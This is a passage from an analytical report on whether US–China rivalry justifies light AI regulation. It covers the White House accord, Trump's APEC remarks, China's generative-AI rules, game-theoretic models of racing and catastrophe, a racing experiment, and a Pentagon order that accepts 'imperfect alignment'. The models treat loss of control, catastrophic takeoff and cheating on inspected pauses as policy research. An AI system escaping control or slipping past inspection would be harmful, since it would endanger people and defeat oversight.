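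The signatories agreed that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time, but disagreed about how urgent this was. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Rugaber and colleagues describe the White House meeting, held five weeks before the midterm elections, as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI, so rivalry with China does not explain why the accord exists. The rivalry may help explain why the accord is voluntary, since Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. But Trump also credits the AI boom with extraordinary economic growth, which would give him a reason to leave the companies alone even if China had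 no AI industry.

### What Trump rejected in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

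Trump may not have said "robust". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) uses the same word, citing White House press pool reports. But in *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, he opposes "globalist regulation". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports that he rejected global rules. The two words sound somewhat alike, but opposing robust regulation implies light regulation for American companies at home, while opposing globalist regulation only means refusing to let other countries write the rules. "Globalist" would suit a speech to foreign leaders.

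On either reading, the remark changed no law. IANS notes that Trump did not announce an order, propose a bill or name a rule he wanted to withdraw. He said he was proud that America led the world in AI, but in these reports he did not give competition with China as his reason. People who cite the speech as an example of the race argument are inferring that argument from it.

### Rules that come from rivalry

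Three days before the speech, the Trump administration had widened its export controls on AI chips. These controls are probably the most demanding AI regulation the United States has, and they exist mainly because of China. Rivalry with China also motivated the House chairmen's proposal to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for lighter rules in their March 2025 submissions, but in the same documents they asked the government to work more closely with them on security. They wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly and share classified intelligence about threats.

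Rivalry between nations may even make AI legislation easier to pass. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek reported in September 2026 that competition with China was producing unusually broad agreement in Congress on AI bills. Senator Jim Banks has written of a "dual mandate" to win the race and handle the security problems that come with it.

The race argument mostly supports rules that restrict the rival or keep secrets from it. It does not support rules that protect Americans from American products, such as limits on what a chatbot may tell a teenager. But some safety rules also keep secrets from the rival. If Congress required developers to protect their models' weights as carefully as a defence contractor protects its designs, the work would take engineers away from building better models and might delay the country by a few weeks. But a successful theft could erase its entire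 lead in an afternoon. Arbel and Tokson think that security at American AI companies is often too weak to stop skilled government hackers, especially when the companies are hurrying. Anyone who wants to keep the lead should therefore want this rule, even though it is not light regulation.

### China's binding rules

China has regulated its AI companies since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI took effect, although Sacks assumed that it would not. Companies that offer generative AI services to the public must register their algorithms, pass a security assessment and keep their models' answers in line with "core socialist values". By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

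Competition seems to have softened these rules. An earlier draft required every company to get approval in advance and required everything the models generated to be true, which no developer could have achieved. Officials dropped both requirements. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Abiri cites, argues that China has been lenient for strategic reasons and that this may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. China therefore offers some support to both sides, because its government regulates AI but also relaxes its rules when they look likely to hold its companies back.

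China's rules are nevertheless stricter than any federal rules that bind American developers, and Chinese companies narrowed the gap with American ones while following them. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This suggests that the Chinese government does not expect binding rules to make it lose the race.

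China's experience is a limited guide for the United States. Much of what Chinese officials check is political, and a developer can teach a chatbot to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square without learning whether it would help someone make a weapon. China is also behind the United States in AI, so it can make up for some of the time it spends on paperwork by copying the leader, which the United States can't do.

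### What rules cost in speed

For an argument about speed, the race argument comes with remarkably few figures. Abiri collects several from AI and other industries.

| Regulation | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Chinese security assessment of Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot, 2023 | Public launch delayed by about six months |
| The same assessment for most leading Chinese models | Passed within weeks, once the paperwork was standard |
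| British "sandbox", in which financial firms test products under supervision | Authorisation 40 per cent faster than usual |
| American drug reviews, after reforms that began in 1992 | Median time down from 26.6 months to 9.9 |
| American banking rules after the 2008 financial crisis | Costs up by more than $50 billion a year |

Only the Chinese cases concern AI. ERNIE Bot's six-month delay is less alarming than it seems, even though America's whole lead over China is about that long. Baidu spent most of that time waiting for officials to finish the rules, which took effect in August 2023, and it released the chatbot to the public at the end of that month. It could also keep training its next model in the meantime, since the rules apply to public services and not to research.

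The other figures are less encouraging than Abiri suggests. The British sandbox and the American drug reforms show that a well-run regulator is faster than a badly run one, but they don't show that regulation is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month regulatory review of each frontier model would be longer than any recent estimate of the American lead. Abiri also cites a survey in which 57 per cent of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main thing that would help their market grow, but that market was digital assets, such as cryptocurrency.

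A rule's effect on a country's lead in AI depends on whether it delays the release of models or slows the research behind them. If the United States is seven months ahead and a safety review adds two months to every American release, the gap between the two countries' released models falls to five months and stays there, provided that developers keep working during the reviews. The gap in research does not change. If complying with the rules instead slows American research by a tenth, the lead shrinks by 1.2 months every year and disappears after nearly six years if China keeps its pace. The lead would last longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American work.

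The safety reports that California and New York require are presumably much cheaper than either of these examples. A frontier developer has thousands of employees and already tests its models for its own purposes, so the extra work is mostly writing up the results. The cost would be a greater burden for a start-up, but start-ups rarely keep a country ahead in frontier AI.

The last two years provide a crude direct test of premise 4. If light regulation keeps the US lead, the lead should have grown after Trump revoked Biden's order. It has not clearly grown from its average of about seven months between 2023 and 2025. Trump also loosened export controls for much of this period, which may have hidden a benefit from deregulation. But Biden's order required little more than reports from companies, so revoking it could not have saved them much time.

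### Do rules slow the leader?

People who think that rules slow the leading country give several reasons. They argue that compliance takes money and attention away from improving models, and that approval takes time in an industry where a few months can make a product look old. Talented people and investors may also go elsewhere. In a survey by the British group Tech Nation, 43 per cent of technology company founders said they were considering moving their headquarters out of the country. Critics of regulation usually cite Europe as the cautionary example. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry".

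The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri quotes at length, gives the best reply to the European example. Bradford accepts that digital regulation has real costs, especially for small companies, but attributes most of Europe's weakness in technology to other causes. European start-ups find it harder to raise capital, hire foreigners and dismiss staff, and their founders suffer more if they go bankrupt. Russia's record also supports this view, since it had hardly any AI rules and fell far behind. Still, European politicians seem to believe that their rules have some economic cost. The European Parliament agreed in 2026 to weaken and delay its AI rules, according to Axios, and British ministers put off an AI bill partly for fear of discouraging investment.

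Abiri's own reply is that a country gains very little by going faster. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose the better of two anonymous answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent between January 2024 and February 2025. Abiri concludes that a country that gives up safety rules to go faster accepts lasting risks for a temporary lead. Supporters of light regulation can reply that such a small lead is easily lost, which is again the tension between premises 2 and 3.

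Arbel and Tokson think it is a mistake to describe AI as a race between nations. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but see it as the same kind of advantage as a lead in any other industry. Governments weigh the benefits of leading in medicines or cars against the harm those products can do, and nobody proposes abolishing drug trials because China also makes drugs. Talk of a race makes deregulation seem necessary when it is one option among several. They add that it gives companies that neglect safety "a convenient alibi".

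The strongest objection to Arbel and Tokson is that weighing costs and benefits does not settle the matter in their favour, because even a small chance that self-improving AI would make a short lead permanent could outweigh a great deal of ordinary harm. Cars carry no comparable possibility. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last, and they think it would be reckless for any country to build such a system before anyone can reliably control it. A supporter of light regulation who fears losing the race because of self-improving AI also has to take seriously the danger of building it without reliable control.

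The regulation half of premise 4 is therefore plausible for some rules and weak for others. A compulsory review as slow as an American drug review could erase the whole lead, at least in released models. American legislators have mostly been debating safety reports and audits, which could not cause that much delay. The six companies that signed the White House accord have already promised to pay for controls, auditors and board committees, so a law requiring the same things would slow them very little if they were planning to keep that promise.

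## Mathematical models of racing and safety

Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out when racing would lower safety. Their models can show which assumptions lead to neglect of safety, and supporters of racing make some of the same assumptions. The models cannot show whether governments and companies really neglect safety.

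### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

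A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is the team's "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by a gap of Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s on average. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is worth just under s − Δ. Overtaking pays if

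s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which is the same as s > Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing. It therefore chooses the highest safety at which the follower gains nothing by overtaking, which is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the follower's options look like this:

| Leader's safety | Follower's payoff if it overtakes | Follower's payoff if it lets the leader win |
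|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The leader has to cut its safety to 0.4 before the follower gives up, so the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If e = 1, the follower gets nothing from the leader's success and keeps undercutting until the leader's safety falls to 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e = 0.2, the follower gains nothing by overtaking even a completely safe leader, and the chance of disaster is zero.

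This is safety underinvestment in the strict sense. With e = 0.5, the leader gets an average payoff of 0.4 and the follower gets 0.2. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and get 1, and the follower would get 0.5. Both would prefer that, but the follower could then get 0.8 by taking fewer precautions, so a promise to be careful would not hold unless somebody could enforce it.

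The formula is awkward for supporters of the argument from rivalry because, in this model, their premises imply that the winner of the race will be careless. Premise 2 is that the gap, Δ, is small, and premise 3 is that losing to the rival would be terrible, which makes e large. Safety is Δ divided by e, so it is low. Race framing may lower it further by raising e, and doubling e cancels out the benefit of doubling the lead.

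The formula also gives some support to defenders of racing. A country with a wide lead can be careful and still stay ahead, which is a reasonable argument for export controls or anything else that widens the gap. It is hard to say how wide the gap would have to be, because a gap of 0.2 means a lead big enough to allow a fifth of full precautions, and nobody knows how many months of work full precautions would take.

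### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average danger when teams' capabilities are random. They compared teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 and random capabilities between 0 and 2.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If they know only their own | If they know everyone's |
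|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. The average gap between them here is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

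The more surprising result is that ignorance is safest. A team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, while a team that knows it is far ahead cannot be safer than completely safe. (If enmity is low and capability matters little, though, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.)

The model does not give governments a reason to stop trying to measure each other's progress, because its ignorant teams still know the true range of possible capabilities and make no systematic errors. Real governments that lack information can wildly overestimate a rival, as the United States did in the missile gap, and such overestimates probably make a race worse.

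Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a more specific method to the same model, in which every company promises to give away part of any enormous profits it makes from AI. This makes losing less bad, so companies behave as if e were lower. In the earlier example, with a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the companies might pledge half the prize to causes they mostly like. If they consider such a donation a fifth as bad as a disaster, the effective e falls to 0.28 and the chance of disaster falls from 60 to 28 per cent.

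Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such a pledge when the competition is most dangerous. They admit that a company with the world's most powerful AI might be able to get out of its pledge. A country would be able to do so more easily, because no court could make it pay.

### Companies racing through a takeoff

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone chooses once. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a period of many months, from when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Economists and AI researchers often call such a period a takeoff, because AI speeds up its own development.

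In one mathematical model, three companies divide their compute between serving customers, research on AI capabilities, and research on safety. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Capable AI systems are dangerous, and training a stronger one adds further danger. Safety research reduces both dangers as knowledge builds up, so a slower takeoff gives it more time to work.

A company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the danger enough. Gan measures danger as a hazard rate. A rate of 1 per cent a month for a year gives about an 11 per cent chance of catastrophe. The minimum reduction that a racing company requires has three parts.

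1. Profits that come later are worth less. This adds 0.25 percentage points.
2. A catastrophe would also destroy the other two companies, but a racing company does not count their losses. This adds 0.5.
3. Arriving earlier improves the company's odds of winning a commercial prize. This adds 7.5.

A racing company therefore delays by a month only if doing so lowers the hazard by at least about 8.3 points. If a common rule held all three companies to the same pace, the threshold would be only 0.25 points, because every company's losses would count and slowing down would not change any company's odds of winning the prize.

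| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After 69 months, 0.06 per cent of a company's compute would therefore be more than all the compute it had at the start, so the figure does not amount to a complete halt.

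Restraint by one company lowers the risk much less than a common rule does. If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 per cent, the other two cut theirs only from 50 per cent to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 57 per cent.

Audits alone do not slow the race either. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed, so each company gains as much as before from going faster. Suppose the audits led every company to raise safety research from 5 per cent of its compute to 25. The companies would respond by raising capability research from 50 per cent to 75, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent. The chance would be 4 per cent if the companies did the same safety research under a common rule on speed. Audits could therefore help considerably in this model, but they would leave most of the danger in place.

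Gan also finds that if companies published every discovery immediately, they would slow to the common pace without any rule, because nobody could get ahead. Real companies publish late and withhold some discoveries. Foreign rivals could also read the published discoveries, which the model leaves out.

All these numbers describe an assumed scenario. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and adjusted the importance of arriving early until the companies in the model did so. The model therefore takes the 18-month takeoff as given and estimates how much more slowly the same companies would go if they chose their pace together.

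That estimate depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead of 75, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent, so the benefit falls from 69 percentage points to 21. If that chance in a race is below about 12 per cent, the assumed race can't be an equilibrium, however much arriving early matters, because impatience and the danger that companies ignore would be enough to make them go even faster. In the model, companies also earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose no income by moving compute into research. Real companies have bills to pay, so they would probably race less hard.

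### A leader and a follower

A government can impose a common rule on its own companies but not on another country's. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the model to a leading country and a follower six months behind.

If the leader stops, the follower takes longer than six months to catch up, because it has less and less to learn from the leader. If the follower's own research is steady, the ratio of the catch-up time to the original lead is

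(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that learns nothing from the leader catches up in six months. If half its progress comes from learning, it needs a little over eight months, and if four fifths does, about twelve. Gan assumes twelve, again following the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured the true share for China.

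The leader can therefore pause alone for a while. In Gan's scenario, the global chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race. If the leader pauses for twelve months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent. If the follower also pauses for those twelve months, the chance falls only slightly further, to 27 per cent. The follower's cooperation matters mainly because it allows a longer pause. Pausing alone for twelve months uses up the leader's whole lead, but a joint pause of 24 months reduces the chance to 7 per cent.

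In this model, some domestic safety rules increase global risk. A ceiling on the leader's monthly risk reduces the danger from the leader's own AI, but it raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80 per cent to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when AI systems are most dangerous, and the follower catches up and has dangerous systems of its own. This is the best formal support for premise 4 in any of these models, but it depends on when restraint occurs, since pausing early greatly reduces the danger.

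A joint pause can last only if neither country gains by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country secretly races while the other pauses, the racing country gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. These payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the one in which A and B automated their missile launches.

Suppose that inspectors catch the cheat in time with probability p. The other country then starts racing again, and the cheat gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

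p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors need not be certain of catching a cheat, as long as they catch it before it has overtaken the other side.

Inspectors have less time to find a secret project as the pause goes on, because both countries keep buying chips and a project that starts later goes faster. At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to overtake the frozen leader. After a year it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors therefore have to search harder over time, and in Gan's example both countries would find inspection too expensive after 18.9 months. If inspection cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to a pause.

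A closer race leaves even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader could overtake it in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. No agreement would last at the cost of inspection that Gan usually assumes. This is a problem for people who want the two countries to wait until they are evenly matched before negotiating.

The payoffs depend on the values a country places on survival and on control, and Gan says that no evidence guides those values. The 18.9 months should therefore not be quoted as a forecast. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth of compute. An agreement that also limited the building of new data centres would presumably slow the shrinking.

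### When regulation helps and when it harms

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) argue in *To regulate or not* that regulators can do harm by making developers too careful. In their model, developers copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating the best strategy. Careful developers move at speed 1, while careless ones move at a higher speed s, but each careless developer has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won.

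In a short race, the final prize matters much more than anything the developers earn along the way. Two careful developers share the prize. Two careless ones also share it, but they earn it s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p, so both are better off careless if s(1 − p) > 1. But a careless developer competing against a careful one takes the whole prize, so carelessness spreads even where it leaves everyone worse off. The results below are for developers who can go one and a half times as fast by ignoring safety.

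| Risk of disaster | What developers do | What is best for them together | Effect of safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignoring safety | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Ignore safety | Being careful | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Take care | Being careful | None |

The general cut-offs are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). With more developers, rules help over a wider range, and the range in which developers are careful anyway disappears, because at least one is likely to be careless and win.

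In a long race, by contrast, everyday earnings matter more than a distant prize, and careful developers tend to do well without any rules. Individual and common interests still conflict under some conditions, but there developers are too careful for the common good, and regulators would do better to encourage risk.

This seems to support light regulation when the danger is low, but Han and colleagues count only the developers' own earnings as social welfare. In their main model, a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. They extend the model to disasters that hurt every developer in the race, but never count harm to anyone outside it. That is why a 30 per cent risk of disaster can be best for everyone in the model. This way of measuring welfare may be sensible for a start-up that could go bankrupt, but few people would accept it for an AI that might help someone start an epidemic.

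### When danger makes rivals slow down

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that two companies may stop racing without any agreement if the danger is great enough. In their analysis, each company chooses at every moment how fast to go, from 0 to 1, while safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g whatever they do. Whenever the leading AI model is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies can race at full speed, or they can avoid this risk by keeping pace with safety knowledge.

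A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, modelled as a constant hazard, compares with two cut-offs.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. Racing together makes each company's profits grow faster by this amount than keeping pace with safety, and that outweighs the danger.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, each company races if it expects the other to race, and both can keep pace with safety if each expects the other to.
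- Above (1 − g)α, racing for ever is no longer stable. Even if its rival never slows down, the leader gains by slowing for a while, because a disaster would end its own profits.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research lowers both, and patience also favours restraint. Between the two cut-offs, the problem is trust between the companies, and a change in what they expect of each other could be enough to end the race.

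The result for high danger is relevant to premise 5, because a leader may want to slow down even if its rival will not. Not every dangerous race ends well, however. If AI models are already far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader loses too much by waiting for that knowledge to catch up and races on, so restraint is easier to start early.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In another version of the model, each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival releases a product. A company that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices, and if the danger is moderate, both companies will race once the delay exceeds a certain length. In practice, companies keep new AI models to themselves for weeks or months before release. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators follow research inside the companies.

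Armstrong and colleagues found that information about rivals made the race more dangerous, whereas here it makes restraint easier. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Companies that choose repeatedly can also use it to respond when a rival cheats. Real companies release new AI models every few months, which is much closer to repeated choices than to a single one.

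Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but the players in their model are companies that care only about profit. A player that also cared about deaths from a disaster would be more willing to slow down.

### When states would choose a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model states directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each state's own interest. Two of them are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

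In one model, two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing is perfectly safe, but a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. If either state loses control, the payoff for both is −C, where C can be greater than 1.

Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays a small part. If one state pauses while the other races, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 18. The chance of disaster falls only from 15 per cent to 12, because the other state is still racing and will probably win. Pausing alone is therefore a poor bargain unless losing control would be extremely bad. Pausing together removes the risk entirely. The formulas give these thresholds for equally capable states:

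| Assumptions | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each state wants to do what the other does, so a moratorium would be stable if they could trust each other to start it. A C of 1.6 means that losing control would be 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good, which is a low threshold for a disaster that might kill everyone.

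A wide lead produces a different problem. If the capability gap is 0.3 under the first row's conditions, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The follower keeps racing unless C is above about 3.9, because cutting corners is its only chance of winning. Supporters of the argument from rivalry fear that one side will pause while the other races, and here the leader pauses out of self-interest.

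The model's treatment of pausing is a weakness that matters a good deal for its conclusion. When both states pause, one of them still wins and gets superintelligence with no risk. Pausing therefore means developing superintelligence slowly and perfectly safely, which is much more attractive than giving it up for an unknown number of years. The effect of uncertainty is also questionable. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas somebody always wins, and more uncertainty only increases the role of luck in deciding the winner.

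They accept that competition still dominates, but argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes expert statements, opinion polls, the declaration 28 countries signed at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, and President Biden's executive order of the same year, which President Trump later revoked. Most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and governments can also become less worried.

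### Assumptions that change the answer

Gan's results for countries depend heavily on what happens after one of them wins. Most of the figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the world from the other country's. If the follower continues and its AI stays dangerous, a twelve-month pause by the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 99 per cent to 94, compared with 80 to 29 under the first assumption. A 24-month joint pause leaves it at 79 per cent instead of 7. Supporters of racing who expect the winner to make the world safe make the same assumption, and it is hard to see how anyone could test it in advance.

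The models also assume that safety work slows developers down. Armstrong and colleagues subtract a team's precautions from its score, Han and colleagues make careful developers slower, and in Gan's model each month of delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize. Some safety work probably helps a company compete, since customers will pay more for an AI system that does what they ask. If most safety work were like that, racing could increase safety, which these models could not show.

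Greater danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Roussel and colleagues', but in Gan's game it can undermine an agreement. The agreement there depends on the threat to start racing again if the other side cheats. When Gan uses the scenario's risks, with an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather let a cheating follower get ahead than resume racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of inspection can deter it. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until the tenth month.

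Each country in these models is also a single player with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years and may value a success before the next election more than safety after it. Chinese and American companies also have their own reasons to race, whatever their governments want.

Most of the models also assume that both sides agree about how dangerous AI is. If they disagree, a stable agreement can disappear even when one side is very worried. For example, if two equally capable states in the first row of the table above put the harm from losing control at 10 and 1, the first pauses and the second races, whatever the other does. The worried state could do more for its own safety by convincing its rival of the danger than by pausing, because the rival would join a moratorium if it put the harm at 1.6 or more.

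## Evidence on whether rivalry lowers safety

The mathematical models predict that close rivals who dread losing will neglect safety. A proper test would compare the same army or company with and without a rival, which is impossible. The evidence therefore comes mainly from a game played online, the Pentagon's orders and budgets, and what AI companies publish about themselves.

### A race between paired players

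For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han paired up strangers and asked each to run a company racing to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. A race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

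The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round: 1 each if both played Safe, 2 each if both played Unsafe, and, if they chose differently, 2.4 for the one who played Unsafe and 0.6 for the one who played Safe.

The danger came at the end. The winner, or both players after a tie, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, someone who had played Unsafe a third of the time therefore had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything. These rules give the following average scores for a nine-round race:

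| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | Unsafe once against a Safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 99 |

At the two higher risks, two players who stayed Safe did far better than two who were reckless. But a player who expected the other to stay Safe could take nearly the whole prize by playing Unsafe just once, whatever the maximum risk. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model undercut each other in much the same way.

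The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They had registered in advance their predictions that people would play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that people's attitude to risk would predict how often they played Unsafe. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play was almost equally common at 60 and 90 per cent, and the gambles that players had chosen in an earlier task did not predict how they played in the race. People did play Unsafe more often at a maximum risk of 10 per cent than at 60 or 90, but the researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing the first results.

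The rival's last move was the best predictor in the main analysis. When a player had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the player would switch to Unsafe by 80 to 90 per cent. A player who would otherwise have switched half the time would switch about 65 per cent of the time. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

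The evidence that falling behind drives Unsafe play is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of playing Unsafe by roughly a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe, the pattern disappeared or reversed. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations found that players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Falling behind may still matter more than attitude to risk, which had no visible effect, but the experiment does not establish this.

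### What the game can show about states

Every player in the experiment had a rival, and the groups differed only in the maximum risk, so the experiment cannot show that rivalry makes people less careful than they would be alone. The researchers also did not choose who fell behind. Players fell behind partly because they had played Safe, so the link between a player's position in the race and their behaviour may not be causal.

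The game suggests that risk-taking can spread between rivals who see each other's every move. Governments usually see much less. Unlike the players, they also have diplomats, inspectors, and generals who remember past accidents. But a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a state that takes risks can harm people in other countries, which gives it less reason to be careful. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits. Han's funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, though the researchers reported that their own predictions had failed.

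The experiment suggests that one mechanism in the models is psychologically plausible, but it does not show how large the effect would be in a defence ministry.

### Hegseth's order

In an AI strategy for the Pentagon dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He added that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment".

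Arbel and Tokson take "alignment" to mean a match between what humans want and what AI does. Hegseth did not define the word, which in a large bureaucracy can also mean getting every office to agree. With either meaning, the instruction to staff was not to wait.

The order put this attitude into practice by requiring that troops have the latest AI models within 30 days of public release and making this a main criterion in choosing suppliers. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside contracting and hiring rules, and set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. The order requires monthly reports from officials on how fast they deploy AI, but not on how often it fails.

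Suppose an intelligence unit uses a model to summarise intercepted radio messages. A new version is better at almost everything but occasionally drops the word "not". To discover this, someone has to compare many summaries with the original messages, probably in several languages. Thirty days may be enough, but that period starts when the company releases the model, whether or not the testers are ready.

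The order is good evidence that a senior official used the race as a reason to accept more risk, but weaker evidence that foreign rivals were the cause. The public text refers to "adversaries" without naming China or Russia, and says the pace of innovation in America's own private sector is fuelling the race.

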